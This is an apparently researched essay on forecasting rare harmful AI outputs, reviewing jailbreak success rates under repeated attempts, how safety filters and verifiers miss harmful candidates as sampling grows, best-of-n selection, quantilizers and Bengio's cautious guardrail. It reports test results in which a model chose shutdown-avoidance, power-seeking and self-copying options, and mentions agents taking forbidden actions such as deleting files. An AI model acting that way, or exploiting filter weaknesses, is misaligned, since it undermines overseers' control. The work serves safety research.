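Random variations against Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 97.6% of requests within 1,000 attempts according to the benchmark's classifier, and on 88.0% according to the other judge. These success rates are fairly close, but the share of requests for which the safeguard held differs fivefold, at 2.4% and 12%. The classifier gave the higher success rate for every pairing of attack and model, but this comparison alone can't show which judge was more accurate.

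A judge can miss a genuine success or count a harmless answer as a success, and the two errors affect a forecast very differently. If a judge misses half of all successes, every request's *p* appears half as large as it is, which shifts the curve to the right but doesn't change its exponent. With an exponent of 0.4, the share of requests for which the safeguard seems to hold would be about a third too high at any large number of attempts.

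False successes change the shape of the curve because they accumulate even on requests the model never answers, which creates the false lower limit on *p* described earlier. An error rate that hardly matters in a small test can therefore account for most of the apparent successes on resistant requests in a large test.

SABER's low forecasting error doesn't show that the judge's verdicts were correct, because the same judge scored both the small test and the large sample used to check the forecast. A forecast can predict the judge's later verdicts accurately and still be wrong about how many requests produced a harmful answer. Human review would be most useful for requests with only one or two recorded successes, since a few false successes among them can change the estimated tail.

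### Forecasting the riskiest of many queries

SABER's main forecasts are for an attacker who makes many attempts at each request, but a deployed model mostly receives different queries, many of them only once. Feng and colleagues point out that the power law disappears if every attempt goes to a new request chosen at random. The chance of at least one success then follows the formula for a single request, with *p* replaced by its average. In the Beta example, that chance is 41% for ten attempts at one random request and 61% for one attempt at each of ten random requests.

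*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) presents a method for forecasting what happens as the number of different queries grows. The method measures each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one output sampled in response to it shows the behaviour. This is *p* for a fixed wording. It is much more informative than a single pass or fail, because two queries that both fail to elicit the behaviour in a test may have a *p* of one in 100 and one in a billion.

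The highest *p* in a set of queries tends to rise with the size of the set, since a larger set is more likely to include an unusually effective query. Let *p*_*N* be the value that only one query in *N* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it often rises according to

−log *p*_*N* ≈ *A* *N*^(−*d*),

where *A* and *d* are constants. This is another power law, but in the number of different queries.

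To forecast from 1,000 test queries, they rank the queries by *p*. Roughly one query in 1,000 should have a *p* as high as the highest value, and roughly one in 100 should have a *p* as high as the tenth-highest. They convert the ten highest values to −log(−log *p*), which should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of *N*, then fit the line and extend it. Suppose one query in 100 has a *p* above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a *p* above one in 10,000. The negative base-ten logarithm of *p* has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase in the number of queries reduces it by a third, the highest *p* should be about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000.

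The Gumbel-tail method is named after one of three distributions that the maximum of many independent values can approach. The mathematics also allows the other two, and Jones and colleagues justify their choice partly by an analogy with how language models improve during training, so experiments are needed to check the method's accuracy here.

To test forecasts of misuse, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments they measured the probability *p* that a query would produce one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling. They forecast the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from a sample of up to 1,000, for two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a method that fitted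 a log-normal distribution to −log *p*.

Across all settings, 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Some of the larger errors matter little in practice, such as being wrong by a factor of 50 about the probability of one exact sentence when that probability is as low as 10^(−30).

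A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku was more realistic. It sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a chosen keyword, which is a crude measure. The forecasts of the highest *p* were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about three for simply using the highest value seen in the test. When the highest *p* was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the method predicted the crossing 75% of the time.

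### Forecasts when nobody is attacking

Jones and colleagues also made forecasts for queries not written to cause harm. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model for a particular use. The prompts covered 21 fields, such as sales, medicine and education, in 15 tones. With each prompt in place, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions that offered two actions, one of them misaligned. There were 41 questions about seeking power, 33 about avoiding shutdown and 33 about the model copying itself or important information elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned action.

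The forecasts again used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. Across all three kinds of action, the average error was 0.05 on a scale from zero to one, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. For questions on which no test prompt had pushed the probability above 50%, the error rose to 0.14, only slightly lower than the log-normal method's 0.18. These cases matter most, because the test alone would have given no warning.

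The share of prompts that would push the model above 50% was harder to predict. When no prompt in the test did so, the Gumbel-tail forecast was wrong by a factor of about 11 on average, and the log-normal forecast by a factor of more than 10,000. Averaging the forecasts from many separate test sets reduced the Gumbel-tail error to a factor of about 3.4, so a large part of the error came from the chance selection of prompts for each test.

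This experiment is closer than the misuse tests to the case of an ordinary generator, because its prompts asked for help with normal work. The extremes of *p* still followed a fairly regular pattern, so the pattern doesn't depend on an attacker. But each question gave the model two options, one of them a misaligned action. An agent at work has to come up with its own actions, and may propose misaligned ones much less often, or in forms the questions don't cover. The results therefore don't measure how often an agent would propose harmful actions in real work.

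The experiments also don't give a miss rate, since no filter screened the model's choices. One could in principle apply the method to a filtered system by measuring, for each task, the probability that the generator proposes a harmful candidate and the filter accepts it. This is an inference from the method that none of the experiments tested.

### Getting more from each attempt

Researchers often forecast success rates by fitting a straight line to a log-log plot of the rates measured in a small test. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can work badly. The plotted points are not independent, because the rates at 10, 50 and 100 attempts all come from the same data. Some points are also more uncertain than others, and the rates may follow a power law only beyond the number of attempts tested. Some of the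 fitted lines predicted success rates above 100%.

Like SABER, their alternative fits a Beta distribution directly to the success counts. It also chooses which request to try next, always picking one with the fewest successes so far and breaking ties by the fewest attempts. Kazdan and colleagues derive the best allocation for a simpler estimator, assuming that the tester already knows each *p*. The number of attempts at a request should be proportional to the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)^(2*k*−1), which is largest when *p* is 1/(2*k*). For a forecast at 1,000 attempts, a request with *p* = 0.0005 should therefore get about 3,000 times as many attempts as one with *p* = 0.01, which will almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts.

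The method was tested on attacks, mathematics problems and programming problems, with 10,000 recorded attempts at each item. Using 10,000 attempts in total, or at most about 1% of the data, it came closer to the full results than the older methods did. It is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the attempts. The clearest evidence that choosing them helps comes from simulated data, where it helped most in sets with many easy items and a few very hard ones.

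Another way to need fewer attempts is to make the rare outcome more common and then correct for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample from an altered copy of a model that gives harmful answers more often. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. An answer that is 1,000 times more likely under the copy counts as one-thousandth of a success. This technique, importance sampling, matched ordinary estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate a *p* of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

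Angell and colleagues also sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests without adding any attack. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in a single attempt, always picking the most likely next word fragment. It gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them within 10,000 random samples per request. The share rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo 3 7B, an open model.

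These figures are sensitive to the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would show at least one false success even if the model never complied. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge made far fewer errors on Olmo's answers, at most about one in 50,000 if they were spread evenly across requests. That limit may not apply to the other models, because they answer differently.

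### Where the assumptions fail

All these forecasts assume that the queries in the test come from the same distribution as the queries in use. Small differences in wording can break this assumption. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to make it more effective, *p* often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, *p* was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25. A test with one wording per request could miss most of that risk.

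The same paper reports accurate forecasts for unseen queries, but the check was easy. It divided 7,725 rewordings at random, 30% for the test and 70% to represent later use. With 25 rewordings of each request, practically every request had versions in both groups. The result supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests, but provides little evidence about new kinds of request. Changing the generator also changes the distribution of candidates that a filter screens, and the auto-mode tests showed how much the miss rate can differ between sets of candidates.

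Independence fails when later attempts use what earlier ones revealed. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attacks that adapt and models that repair their own code after seeing it fail. If attempts improve with experience, a forecast based on early ones will be too low. Independence also fails when attempts are too similar. If 1,000 candidates fall into 50 groups and the filter always gives the same verdict within a group, a test with no misses amounts to only 50 independent trials. The miss rate could then be nearly 6%, not 0.3%.

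The last assumption is that the tail keeps its shape beyond the range of the test. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders. They also fitted their line to ten queries, so one unusual query can change its slope.

Biroli's results show how large the error could be for repeated attacks. In his fit for the larger Qwen model, the exponent triples between 100 and 10,000 attempts. A forecast that kept the exponent at its starting value of about 0.5 would predict that a tenth of the requests still unsuccessful after 100 attempts would remain so after 10,000. With the rising exponent, only about a hundredth would. Rising exponents could also explain why SABER tends to underestimate attack success, although there could be other causes.

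The error can also go the other way. Kazdan and colleagues consider a set of requests where the share for which the safeguard still holds after *k* attempts is the sum of two power laws, a large one that falls quickly and a small one that falls slowly. Suppose this share is 0.9*k*^(−0.5) + 0.05*k*^(−0.1). Extending the trend between 10 and 100 attempts predicts a share of about 0.2% at a million attempts, but the true share is 1.3%, because nearly all of it by then comes from the slowly falling term.

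Some requests may never succeed. Feng and colleagues show how to add a group with *p* = 0 to their model. A small test can barely distinguish this group from requests with *p* = 0.0001, which fail all of their first 100 attempts 99% of the time. After 100,000 attempts, nearly all the requests with *p* = 0.0001 would have succeeded at least once, while those with *p* = 0 would still have no successes.

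## The view that any imperfect filter fails when enough candidates are screened

A filter can fail without anyone trying to defeat it. If the generator sometimes proposes harmful candidates and the filter sometimes accepts them, a long enough run will almost certainly include a harmful one that the filter accepts. On this view, the main lesson of the attack results, that a low failure rate gives little protection over many trials, also applies to ordinary generators.

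### Systems that use every accepted candidate

Suppose a generator proposes *n* candidates and the system uses all those that the filter accepts, as an agent does when it carries out thousands of approved actions. A share *h* of the candidates is harmful, and the filter accepts a share *m* of those, so the expected number of misses is

*n* × *h* × *m*.

If *h* and *m* are both 1%, screening 10,000 candidates produces one miss on average. If the candidates are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. This is the formula for repeated attempts with *h* × *m* in place of *p*.

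The expected number of misses grows in proportion to *n*, so the miss rate has to fall as fast as *n* grows to keep that number constant. Screening ten times as many candidates, for example, requires cutting the miss rate to a tenth. If one action in 10,000 were harmful (an invented figure), a filter with the 17% miss rate of Claude Code's auto mode would let through about 17 harmful actions in a million.

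Correlated errors don't change the expected number of misses, but they do change the chance of at least one. If misses always came in groups of 50 similar candidates, one expected miss per 10,000 candidates would mean roughly a 2% chance of a group getting through, compared with a 63% chance of at least one miss if errors were independent. That is much better for an operator who can't tolerate a single miss, and worse for one who can repair isolated mistakes but not 50 at once.

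Misses can also affect later work. *NOVA* (2026) models AI systems that search for new knowledge and keep whatever a verifier accepts. The paper calls the buildup of invalid results in the retained set a contamination trap. That set then influences what the system generates next. A harmful change that an agent makes to shared code could persist in the same way, although this is an inference from a model of research.

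The expected number of misses grows with *n*, but so does the amount of useful work, and the risk per candidate stays the same. Whether one miss in 10,000 means the filter has "failed" therefore depends on how much harm a miss does. The view is most convincing when the harm is irreversible, because the useful work done before the first miss doesn't make up for it.

### Systems that need only one accepted candidate

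Many systems draw candidates until the filter accepts one, then stop. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) showed why this is attractive in *Large Language Monkeys*. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% at least once with 250 attempts each. But the unit tests used to select a successful attempt would also determine what counts as a success, so this kind of experiment can't reveal programs that pass the tests but are still wrong.

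The chance that the accepted candidate is harmful follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose that, on a given task, a share *h* of candidates is harmful, a share *g* is good, and the rest are useless but harmless. The filter accepts a share *m* of the harmful ones, a share *t* of the good ones and none of the useless ones. Each candidate then has a probability *hm* + *gt* of acceptance. For the first acceptance to be a harmful candidate in position *j*, the filter must reject the first *j* − 1 candidates and then accept a harmful one, which has probability

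(1 − *hm* − *gt*)^(*j*−1) × *hm*.

The probability that the first acceptance comes in position *j*, harmful or good, is the same expression with *hm* + *gt* as its last factor. Dividing one by the other cancels the rejections and leaves

*hm* / (*hm* + *gt*).

This share does not depend on *j*. A candidate that the filter accepts on the thousandth draw is as likely to be harmful as one that it accepts on the first. More sampling on one task only raises the chance of getting an accepted candidate. The share is also the same if the system screens a whole batch and picks one of the accepted candidates at random.

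The same filter can produce very different results on different tasks. In the next table, the filter accepts 1% of harmful candidates and 95% of good ones on both tasks.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful candidates | 1% | 50% |
| Good candidates | 99% | 0.1% |
| Useless candidates | none | 49.9% |
| Average number of draws until acceptance | 1.06 | 168 |
| Chance that the accepted candidate is harmful | 0.01% | 84% |

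The filter is 95 times as likely to accept a good candidate as a harmful one. On the hard task, however, harmful candidates are 500 times as common as good ones, so most of the candidates it accepts are harmful.

Limiting the number of draws helps on the hard task. The chance that the system ends up with a harmful candidate is 1.5% if it stops after three draws, 4.9% after ten and 84% after 1,000. This chance is close to *n* × *h* × *m* for small *n* and then levels off. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the corresponding result for correct answers. With few samples, misses lower the success rate by at most the number of samples times the average miss rate. With many samples, the success rate approaches a ceiling that further sampling can't raise. Claude Code's rule of stopping after three denials in a row acts as such a limit.

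The limit matters even more when tasks differ. The results below assume that half of a system's tasks are like the easy one and half are like the hard one.

| Most draws allowed per task | Tasks with an accepted candidate | Accepted candidates that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 53% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 72% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 42% |

For each task, the chance that an accepted result is harmful stays fixed. The overall share of harmful acceptances rises because the easy tasks finish almost immediately, so nearly all later acceptances come from hard tasks. For much the same reason, the most resistant requests come to dominate an attacker's average success rate.

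### Unit tests as the filter

Stroebl and colleagues ran the main experiment on this problem with an ordinary generator. Language models wrote short Python programs for HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks, and the tasks' original unit tests served as the filter. The researchers used HumanEval+, a much larger set of tests, to check whether the accepted programs were correct. The models wrote at least 200 programs per task, starting fresh each time with no feedback from the tests. A typical incorrect program that passed the filter converted decimal numbers to whole numbers, an error the original tests missed because they included only whole numbers.

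The share of newly accepted programs that were wrong grew with the number of attempts. For most tasks, a model either nearly always succeeded or rarely did, so after a few attempts mostly the hard tasks remained.

To find the best number of attempts, the researchers gave one point for accepting a correct program and zero if every program failed the tests. They deducted 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for accepting a wrong program, and averaged the scores over 1,000 random orderings of the same programs. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even though the scoring did not penalize additional attempts. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero attempts.

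The paper also describes a simple model with only easy and hard tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of the tasks are easy, and a program has an 87% chance of being correct on an easy task and a 13% chance on a hard one. Every correct program passes the tests, and so does a quarter of the wrong ones. Then 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong. The share rises to 42% on the second attempt and 58% on the third, and approaches 63% with further attempts. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, a third attempt is harmful on average.

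Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Some of these models could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt, even with unlimited attempts. Much of this came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct.

More attempts were worthwhile for the Code Llama and Command models when errors did little harm. The share of wrong answers rose much more slowly for these models than for Llama 3.1 70B, where it rose steeply. Stroebl and colleagues found no explanation for the difference and did not check whether the models had seen the benchmark in training. A model that had learned to pass the original tests without solving the tasks would not quite be a typical generator.

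### Later evidence on misses

The same rise appears in mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before the verifier had accepted one answer and rejected another. Human experts judged 28% of the accepted answers to be wrong when two attempts were enough, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. Two language models that judged accepted answers found the same trend but much lower shares, rising from 12% to 24% for one and from 7% to 13% for the other. The trend is therefore more reliable than the levels. Some of the answers judged wrong reached the correct result by faulty reasoning, which is a milder failure than a program that doesn't work.

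Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested resampling with 144 pairs of models. In each pair, one model proposed answers and the other checked them. They expected accuracy to approach the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Precision predicted the gains well with up to ten attempts per problem, and better than it did with three.

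For a varied set of tasks, though, precision measured by pooling all the accepted answers can be far too optimistic. In the example with half easy and half hard tasks, 99.5% of the candidates accepted in a single round are good, because almost all of them come from easy tasks. With unlimited resampling, the figure falls to 58%. A developer who measures a filter on one candidate per task and then deploys it with resampling would therefore overestimate its precision.

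The miss rate matters most when good candidates are rare. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) added simulated misses to stored answers on four difficult sets of problems, where between 1% and 9% of the answers were correct. At a miss rate of 5% and an average of 16 attempts per problem, most of the problems that the model had no real chance of solving ended with an accepted wrong answer. This is consistent with the 56% chance of at least one miss in 16 independent attempts (1 − 0.95^16). The paper studied how to divide attempts among problems, and the advantage of the better method fell by about 40% at a miss rate of 2% and almost vanished at 5%. The miss rate therefore has to be well below the share of correct answers. Most of the trained reward models that Bae tested on hard problems could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

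Verifiers can also be strongly biased towards accepting answers. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a verification error were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. At that ratio, a verifier that rejects 5% of correct answers would accept about 75% of wrong ones. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accept more wrong answers from models whose answers resemble their own, which is a reason to avoid using closely related models as generator and filter.

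A better generator can raise the filter's miss rate. Iyengar measured the share of wrong HumanEval programs that passed the original tests and found that it rose with the generator's ability, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they had measured the share of *accepted* programs that were wrong, which was higher for weaker models. Both results can be true, because a stronger model's mistakes can be harder to catch but rare enough that its accepted programs are still more reliable. Suppose a strong model gets 90% of its programs right, a weak model gets 10% right, and every correct program passes. With miss rates of 31% and 1.5%, about 3% of the strong model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's.

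With 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a larger Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from a smaller one. Developers may be able to correct this in filters that give a score by setting a separate threshold for each generator. When Iyengar set each threshold so that 90% of the generator's correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with only nine of the 19 reward models, about what chance would produce. Unit tests that only pass or fail a program can't be corrected this way because they have no threshold.

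Using more verifiers is a less dependable remedy. Iyengar examined how eight language-model judges rated about 11,000 wrong answers to mathematics problems, and found that a third of the answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the miss rate from 51% to 53%. On a set of difficult science questions, it cut the miss rate by a quarter. Majority voting removes errors that judges make at random but reinforces errors that most of them share.

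A finding on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, counts against the broadest form of the view. Iyengar ran about 80,000 programs and found no misses on most tasks and high miss rates on a few. Screening more candidates doesn't produce misses on a task where the filter catches every harmful one. An average miss rate above zero therefore doesn't imply that the filter will eventually fail on every task, although it will eventually fail on some task if the system keeps taking on new ones from the same mix.

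Misses can look beneficial if we count only the problems solved. When many problems share one budget of attempts, a miss ends the work on a hopeless problem and frees attempts for the others. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) found that, at moderate budgets, misses helped the usual method of resampling until acceptance solve more problems. A harm filter gets no such benefit, because the accepted candidate that ends the search is harmful.

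### Wrong programs and harmful actions

Stroebl and colleagues consider their theoretical result independent of the subject matter. This is correct for the existence of a ceiling, which needs only arithmetic. The expected number of misses, the chance that an accepted candidate is harmful, and the growing weight of hard tasks under resampling also need only arithmetic, and can be calculated for any filter once *h*, *g*, *m* and *t* are known for the tasks in question. Their size depends on those values, which have been measured for code and mathematics. Extending them to harm filters is an inference, because a wrong program is not a harmful action and evidence about unit tests may not apply to filters for harm.

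The most important difference is that unit tests reject useless programs, so the search continues until a program passes. A filter that checks only for harm should accept a useless but harmless candidate, which ends the search. If the filter in the hard task above accepted 95% of all harmless candidates, useful or not, the chance that the accepted one is harmful would fall from 84% to about 1%. The 84% figure applies to systems that also check whether a candidate does the job, such as an agent that keeps trying actions until its task succeeds. Many agents work this way, so the argument still applies to them, though it is weaker for filters that check only for harm.

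The argument also depends on harmful candidates being common where good ones are rare. This is automatic for programs, because every program that isn't correct is wrong. But an agent that can't find a good action may propose thousands of pointless ones. If 0.1% of its candidates are good and only 0.01% are harmful, the chance that the accepted candidate is harmful is about 0.1%, even if the filter rejects every useless candidate. On the other hand, an agent that can't finish a task by permitted means might turn more often to forbidden ones, such as deleting a file that is in the way. None of the studies of verifiers measured how the harmful rate changes with the difficulty of an agent's task.

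How a harm filter's miss rate varies from task to task is also unknown. Anthropic's test included only 52 real overeager actions, too few to show whether misses are spread evenly or concentrated in a few kinds of work. Iyengar advises developers who rely on automated checks for safety to remeasure the error rates whenever the generator changes, but bases this advice on measurements from code, mathematics and science questions.

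A developer could test the view directly by adapting the method of Rao and colleagues. They would record how many candidates the filter rejected before it accepted each action, then have people check a sample of the accepted actions without seeing that number. If the share of harmful actions rose with the number of rejections, as the share of wrong answers did in mathematics, a strict limit on retries would be worth the tasks it left unfinished.

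## The view that attack results overstate the risk when nobody is attacking

Every request in an attack experiment is harmful, and a single success in many attempts counts as a failure of the safeguard. But when an agent considers 1,000 ways to tidy up a database, few or none of its proposals are harmful, and it carries out only one. Attack success rates could therefore greatly overstate the agent's risk, even if the same filter checks both the attacks and the agent's proposals.

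This argument assumes that an ordinary generator rarely produces harmful candidates and that only one candidate is used. It can hold even if the filter does worse against an ordinary generator than against an attacker, as Claude Code's filter did when it missed a larger share of real overeager actions than of synthetic attacks.

### One candidate chosen from n

Take any kind of outcome, and let *u* be the chance that a single candidate is of that kind. A system draws *n* candidates and chooses one of them by any rule. It can choose a candidate of that kind only if at least one of the *n* is of that kind. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. The chance that the chosen candidate is of that kind is therefore at most

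*n* × *u*.

If the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one is of that kind is 1 − (1 − *u*)^*n*, which is slightly lower than *n* × *u*. But the proof doesn't rely on independence, so the limit still holds if many candidates share the same flaw.

The outcome that matters here is the filter accepting a harmful candidate, so *u* is *h* × *m*. The chance that the system acts on a harmful candidate is then at most *n* × *h* × *m*, which is also the expected number of misses.

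| Harmful rate | Miss rate | Candidates per decision | Highest possible chance of acting on a harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 17% | 1,000 | 1.7% |
| 0.01% | 17% | 10 | 0.017% |

Using an attack's per-attempt probability as a miss rate and ignoring *h* amounts to using the first row. If one candidate in 10,000 is harmful, this overstates the limit by a factor of 10,000.

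Even these limits assume the worst possible rule, which picks a harmful candidate whenever the filter has accepted one. The second row uses the same values as the earlier example of 1,000 proposed actions, where picking at random lowered the chance to one in 100,000.

If the system keeps drawing until the filter accepts something, the average number of draws replaces *n*, and the product gives the exact chance of harm. On the hard task in the previous section, an average of 168 draws, a harmful rate of 50% and a miss rate of 1% give 84%, the same figure as Bayes' rule. So the two views are mathematically consistent. The hard task is dangerous because half of its candidates are harmful, and someone who expects harmful candidates to be rare will doubt that real tasks have such a high harmful rate.

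Many systems use best-of-*n* selection, which means drawing *n* candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) derives how much this changes the probability of each possible output. Let *F* be the share of the generator's outputs that score no higher than a given output, and *F*⁻ the share that score strictly lower. Selection multiplies the output's probability by

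(*F*^*n* − (*F*⁻)^*n*) / (*F* − *F*⁻).

This fraction is a sum of *n* terms that each lie between zero and one, so it can't exceed *n*. When ties are rare, it is close to *n* × *F*^(*n*−1). With ten candidates, the top-scoring output becomes about ten times as likely, an output at the 90th percentile about four times as likely, and the median output about 50 times less likely. With 1,000 candidates, even an output at the 99th percentile becomes about 23 times less likely. Selection can therefore bring the risk near its limit only if the harmful candidates that the filter accepts also score near the very top.

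Selection also can't produce anything that the generator would never have proposed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about exploits, which are outputs that score well without doing the task. The chance that best-of-*n* selection finds a rare exploit depends on how often the generator produces it and how many candidates the system draws. If each output has a one-in-a-billion chance of being a particular exploit, the chance of selecting that exploit from 1,000 candidates is at most one in a million. Training a generator against the filter has no comparable limit, because it can make a very rare output common.

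The limit gives no protection if *n* can grow indefinitely. The same paper cites a bound of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection moves the distribution of outputs from the generator's own. The bound is about 1.4 for ten candidates and 5.9 for 1,000, and as the paper points out, it keeps growing with *n*, though slowly.

Some theoretical work supports moderate values of *n*. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that best-of-*n* selection with a properly tuned *n* achieves the best possible rate of preferred answers, assuming the scoring model usually ranks pairs of the generator's typical outputs correctly. With too many candidates, selection increasingly favours outputs that the scoring model overrates. Their result concerns answer quality, so applying it to harm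 filters is an inference.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor based a design for a safer agent on a similar limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, explains in its summary *New paper* (2015) the problem with agents that always take the action with the highest expected utility. If the utility function leaves out something people care about, that action may sacrifice it. For instance, an agent told only to make money on the stock market might cause a crash.

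Taylor presented her alternative, the quantilizer, in 2016. It starts from a base distribution of actions, which might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*.

Picking from the top tenth makes every action in that tenth ten times as likely as before and rules out all the others. If costs are never negative, the expected cost is therefore at most ten times what it would be under the base distribution. This guarantee holds for any such cost, including one the designers never thought of. For the top fraction *q*, the factor is 1/*q*, which corresponds to *n* in best-of-*n* selection.

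MIRI also reports that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit cost in this way. For example, picking the best of ten candidates (best-of-*n* selection) and picking at random from the top tenth (quantilization) both make any action at most ten times as likely as in a single random draw. But the best of ten ranks at about the 91st percentile on average, while a random pick from the top tenth ranks at the 95th, so quantilization gets more expected utility for the same worst-case increase in cost.

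The guarantee depends heavily on the base distribution. If people would almost never take a catastrophic action, ten times that probability may still be negligible. If the base distribution is an AI model's own proposals, the quantilizer's guarantee depends on how often the model proposes harmful actions. Taylor's design also does poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

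Best-of-*n* selection also behaves poorly in repeated games, partly because its effects can compound over a sequence of actions. Suppose an agent chooses the best of ten candidates at each of ten steps. Selection can then make a given action at most ten times as likely at each step. If any single step could cause the harm, these limits add up, so ten steps carry at most ten times the risk of one. But if the harm requires a particular sequence of ten actions, the factors multiply, and selection can make the sequence up to 10^10 times as likely. A sequence that the generator alone would produce once in a trillion runs could then have a probability of up to 1%. This would require a selection rule that favoured every step, which might happen if the harmful plan scored highly. The *n*-fold limit is therefore much more reassuring for isolated harmful actions than for harmful plans.

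### A cautious estimate of harm

The product *n* × *h* × *m* also falls if the filter misses less. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues proposed a filter for a predictor that uses many theories about the world, any of which could be true. They compare the theories to a committee whose members hold views equally consistent with the evidence, though only one member is right. The majority can approve a harmful action by outvoting that member. Following the member who predicts the most harm avoids this, but then one member with a far-fetched theory could block everything.

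Their compromise is to follow the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. The predictor ranks the theories by posterior probability, which is their probability given the data. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction *r* of the combined probability of that theory and all the more likely ones. It then uses the highest estimate of harm from the remaining theories.

Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and predict that an action has a 0.1%, 1% and 40% chance of causing harm, respectively. If the cutoff *r* is 0.1, the third theory is excluded and the estimate is 1%. If *r* is 0.04, the third theory is included and the estimate is 40%. The average weighted by the theories' probabilities is 2.3%, so a high cutoff can be less cautious than averaging.

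If the cutoff *r* is less than δ times the probability that the predictor gave the true theory before seeing any data, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never below the true risk. This guarantee requires the true theory to be among those the predictor considers, but the observations don't have to be independent. If they are independent, a simpler rule also works after enough data, which is to use the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm.

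The guarantee holds for all actions and times at once. Most filters can make a mistake on each candidate, so their risk grows with the number of candidates, *n*. This filter can underestimate a risk only if it excludes the true theory, and the chance of that ever happening is at most δ, however many actions the agent proposes. As long as the true theory remains, every action that passes has a true risk no higher than the threshold, even if it was chosen as the best-looking action from a large set.

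Nobody knows what probability a predictor gave the true theory at the start. If it began with 1,024 equally likely theories, 95% confidence would require a cutoff below 0.00005. Describing the real world requires an enormous number of theories, so the cutoff would have to be far lower, and the filter would then take many very pessimistic theories into account. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution as an open problem. They also assume exact probabilities, whereas a real predictor would approximate them with a neural network, and they leave open how to correct for the approximation errors.

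### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either on or off. Its average reward is the number of features that are on in both the arm and a hidden pattern, which is one of 1,024 possible patterns. The agent sees the features, learns about the pattern from its rewards, and favours arms that it expects to give high rewards. A game lasts up to 25 rounds, but a reward above a certain level makes the machine explode and ends the game.

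The agent isn't trying to get past the guardrail, but it often proposes dangerous actions because the arms with the highest rewards are also the most likely to explode. This setup is meant to imitate a conflict between safety and something a user wants, such as profit. The absence of an attacker therefore doesn't by itself imply a low harmful rate.

The experiment ran 10,000 games for each guardrail and threshold. With *r* near zero, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With *r* near one, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. In between, it did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a guardrail that used the ordinary average over the theories.

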